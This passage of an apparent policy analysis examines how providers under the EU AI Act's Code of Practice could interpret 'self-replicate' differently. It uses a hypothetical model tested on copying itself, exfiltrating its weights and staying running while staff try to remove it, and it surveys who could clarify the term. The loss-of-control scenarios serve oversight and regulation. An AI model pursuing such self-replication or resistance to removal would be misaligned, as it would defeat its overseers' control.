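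The Code leaves providers to judge, in the first instance, how much risk is acceptable, and better research cannot settle that question. Two companies could use the same excellent test and agree that a model replicates in 5% of runs, yet disagree about whether 5% is too much. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that providers' extensive discretion, together with the industry's role in setting standards, could weaken the constraints on AI agents.

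The arrangement may even give companies a reason to be vague, because the AI Office can more easily enforce an exact threshold than a phrase like "substantially increases the risk", which a company can argue about in each case. The requirement for measurable tiers should prevent the worst of this, but only if the AI Office rejects wording in the Frameworks that merely sounds measurable.

### Two careful providers and one model

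Suppose two companies, Brennick and Tarnfield, have a laboratory train one model for them both. Each sells it under its own name, so each is a provider. They share the results of four tests, each run 50 times.

| Test | Successes in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Start a working copy on a second machine, using files and a password from the testers | 46 |
| Take its own weights out of a mock secure store | 0 |
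| Keep an existing copy running for a day while staff try to remove it | 4 |
| Do all three in sequence | 0 |

Brennick reads "self-replicate" as producing a working copy that does not depend on the original. Its Framework requires extra safeguards if a model does this in at least half of runs. The model succeeded in 92% of runs, so Brennick concludes that it can self-replicate. Brennick therefore blocks the model from connecting to unapproved servers and requires a person to approve each new machine.

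Tarnfield starts from the risk of losing control, and reasons that a copy matters only if the model can get out of secure storage and stay out. It therefore requires the model to complete the whole sequence and sets its threshold at a 10% success rate. The model never succeeds, which puts its true success rate below about 6% (a one-sided 95% confidence bound). Tarnfield concludes that the model cannot self-replicate to a worrying degree and sells it without the extra restrictions.

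Both companies tested thoroughly and left a margin for error, but they reached opposite results because they read one word differently. The methods of interpretation in the European Commission's October report on Commitment 8 can help to compare the two readings:

- **Wording:** in ordinary language, to replicate something is to copy it, which favours Brennick.
- **Context:** recital 110 of the Act refers to models "making copies of themselves", and the Code has a separate term, self-exfiltration, for taking weights out of secure storage. This also favours Brennick.
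- **Purpose:** in cases of doubt, the Code directs signatories to the probability and severity of harm. Tarnfield can argue that copying files on request does little harm, while Brennick can argue that a cautious provider should act before a model is able to escape.

Brennick's reading is better overall, but Tarnfield's is not absurd, and the Commission might struggle to show that Tarnfield was negligent. But Tarnfield could not rely on the Slovak judgment to argue that Brennick's reading was unforeseeable, because that reading is so close to the wording of recital 110.

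The AI Office might not need to settle the definition of "self-replicate". Tarnfield's reading leaves out theft scenarios like Aldermoor's, in which the 46 successful copies matter far more than the failure to leave secure storage. The AI Office could therefore argue that Tarnfield's risk scenarios were inadequate. It would have the evidence because both companies must include all relevant test results in their Model Reports.

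So the rest of the Code can compensate for some of the term's vagueness, but only after the AI Office has examined the reports. Until then, customers can buy the same model with two different levels of protection.

### Who could settle the meaning

The AI Office could clarify the terms fastest. Signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in accordance with the Office's guidance on the Act, so a short note on what counts as self-replication would affect their next assessments, though it would not bind the courts. Even an informal message could help, because Measure 2.1 requires signatories to take account of relevant information from the AI Office and from the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise on enforcement.

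By late 2026, the Commission had started to interpret parts of the Act and the Code, but its published work on the four capabilities consisted of little more than an FAQ on agents, which it called preliminary. The October report on Commitment 8 shows how guidance could be more detailed. It discusses the principle of *effet utile* (that a rule should have practical effect), draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with recommendations, including a checklist for one of the measures.

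The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on high-risk AI systems offer another model for guidance on the four capabilities. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under the draft, a provider could not avoid the high-risk category just by disclaiming high-risk uses in its terms of service if its other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. Guidance on the capabilities could similarly rule out a few evasive readings without specifying every detail.

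The expert bodies that could advise on this have begun meeting. The Scientific Panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk reports that a week earlier, the AI Office briefed the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, on recent developments in AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The AI Office's capacity is less certain. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

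Signatories discuss how to apply the Code in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. Its members know the tests well and could agree, for example, that a replica must keep running without the original to count as self-replication. But their agreement would have no legal force of its own, and they have a commercial interest in reading the terms narrowly. The agreement would also leave out non-signatories such as Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

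A harmonised standard would carry more weight because it brings a presumption of compliance. It could specify how to run a replication test, how many times to run it and how to report the results. In December 2026, Mätzler was still telling providers that the AI Office expected them to follow the Code or match it in another way, which suggests that no standard had yet replaced the Code. Standard-setters would also have the same difficulties with external validity as researchers, and they could end up standardising whatever is easiest to measure.

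Revising the Code would be the most direct way to add definitions. Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of codes of practice where appropriate, particularly as standards emerge. In September 2026, the Commission's website still had the original text of July 2025. The first version took about nine months to write, and the meaning of "self-reasoning" changed during that time, so a revision might not produce stable definitions quickly.

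Only the EU courts can give a binding interpretation of the Act, and they are the slowest route to one. The Commission classified Zalando as a very large platform in April 2023, and the General Court ruled more than 28 months later, with an appeal still possible. On the same timetable, the first judgment on a fine imposed in spring 2027 would come in the second half of 2029. If time horizons kept doubling at the rate METR measured in 2026, they would grow more than 200-fold in 28 months, so a ruling on "long-horizon planning" would concern a model far less capable than those then on sale.

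As of early December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal case against a provider of a general-purpose model. When a case reaches the courts, the judges will have to decide whether the provider met its duties under Article 55. They may be able to do that without defining the four terms, by finding that the provider ignored an obvious scenario or broke its own Framework.
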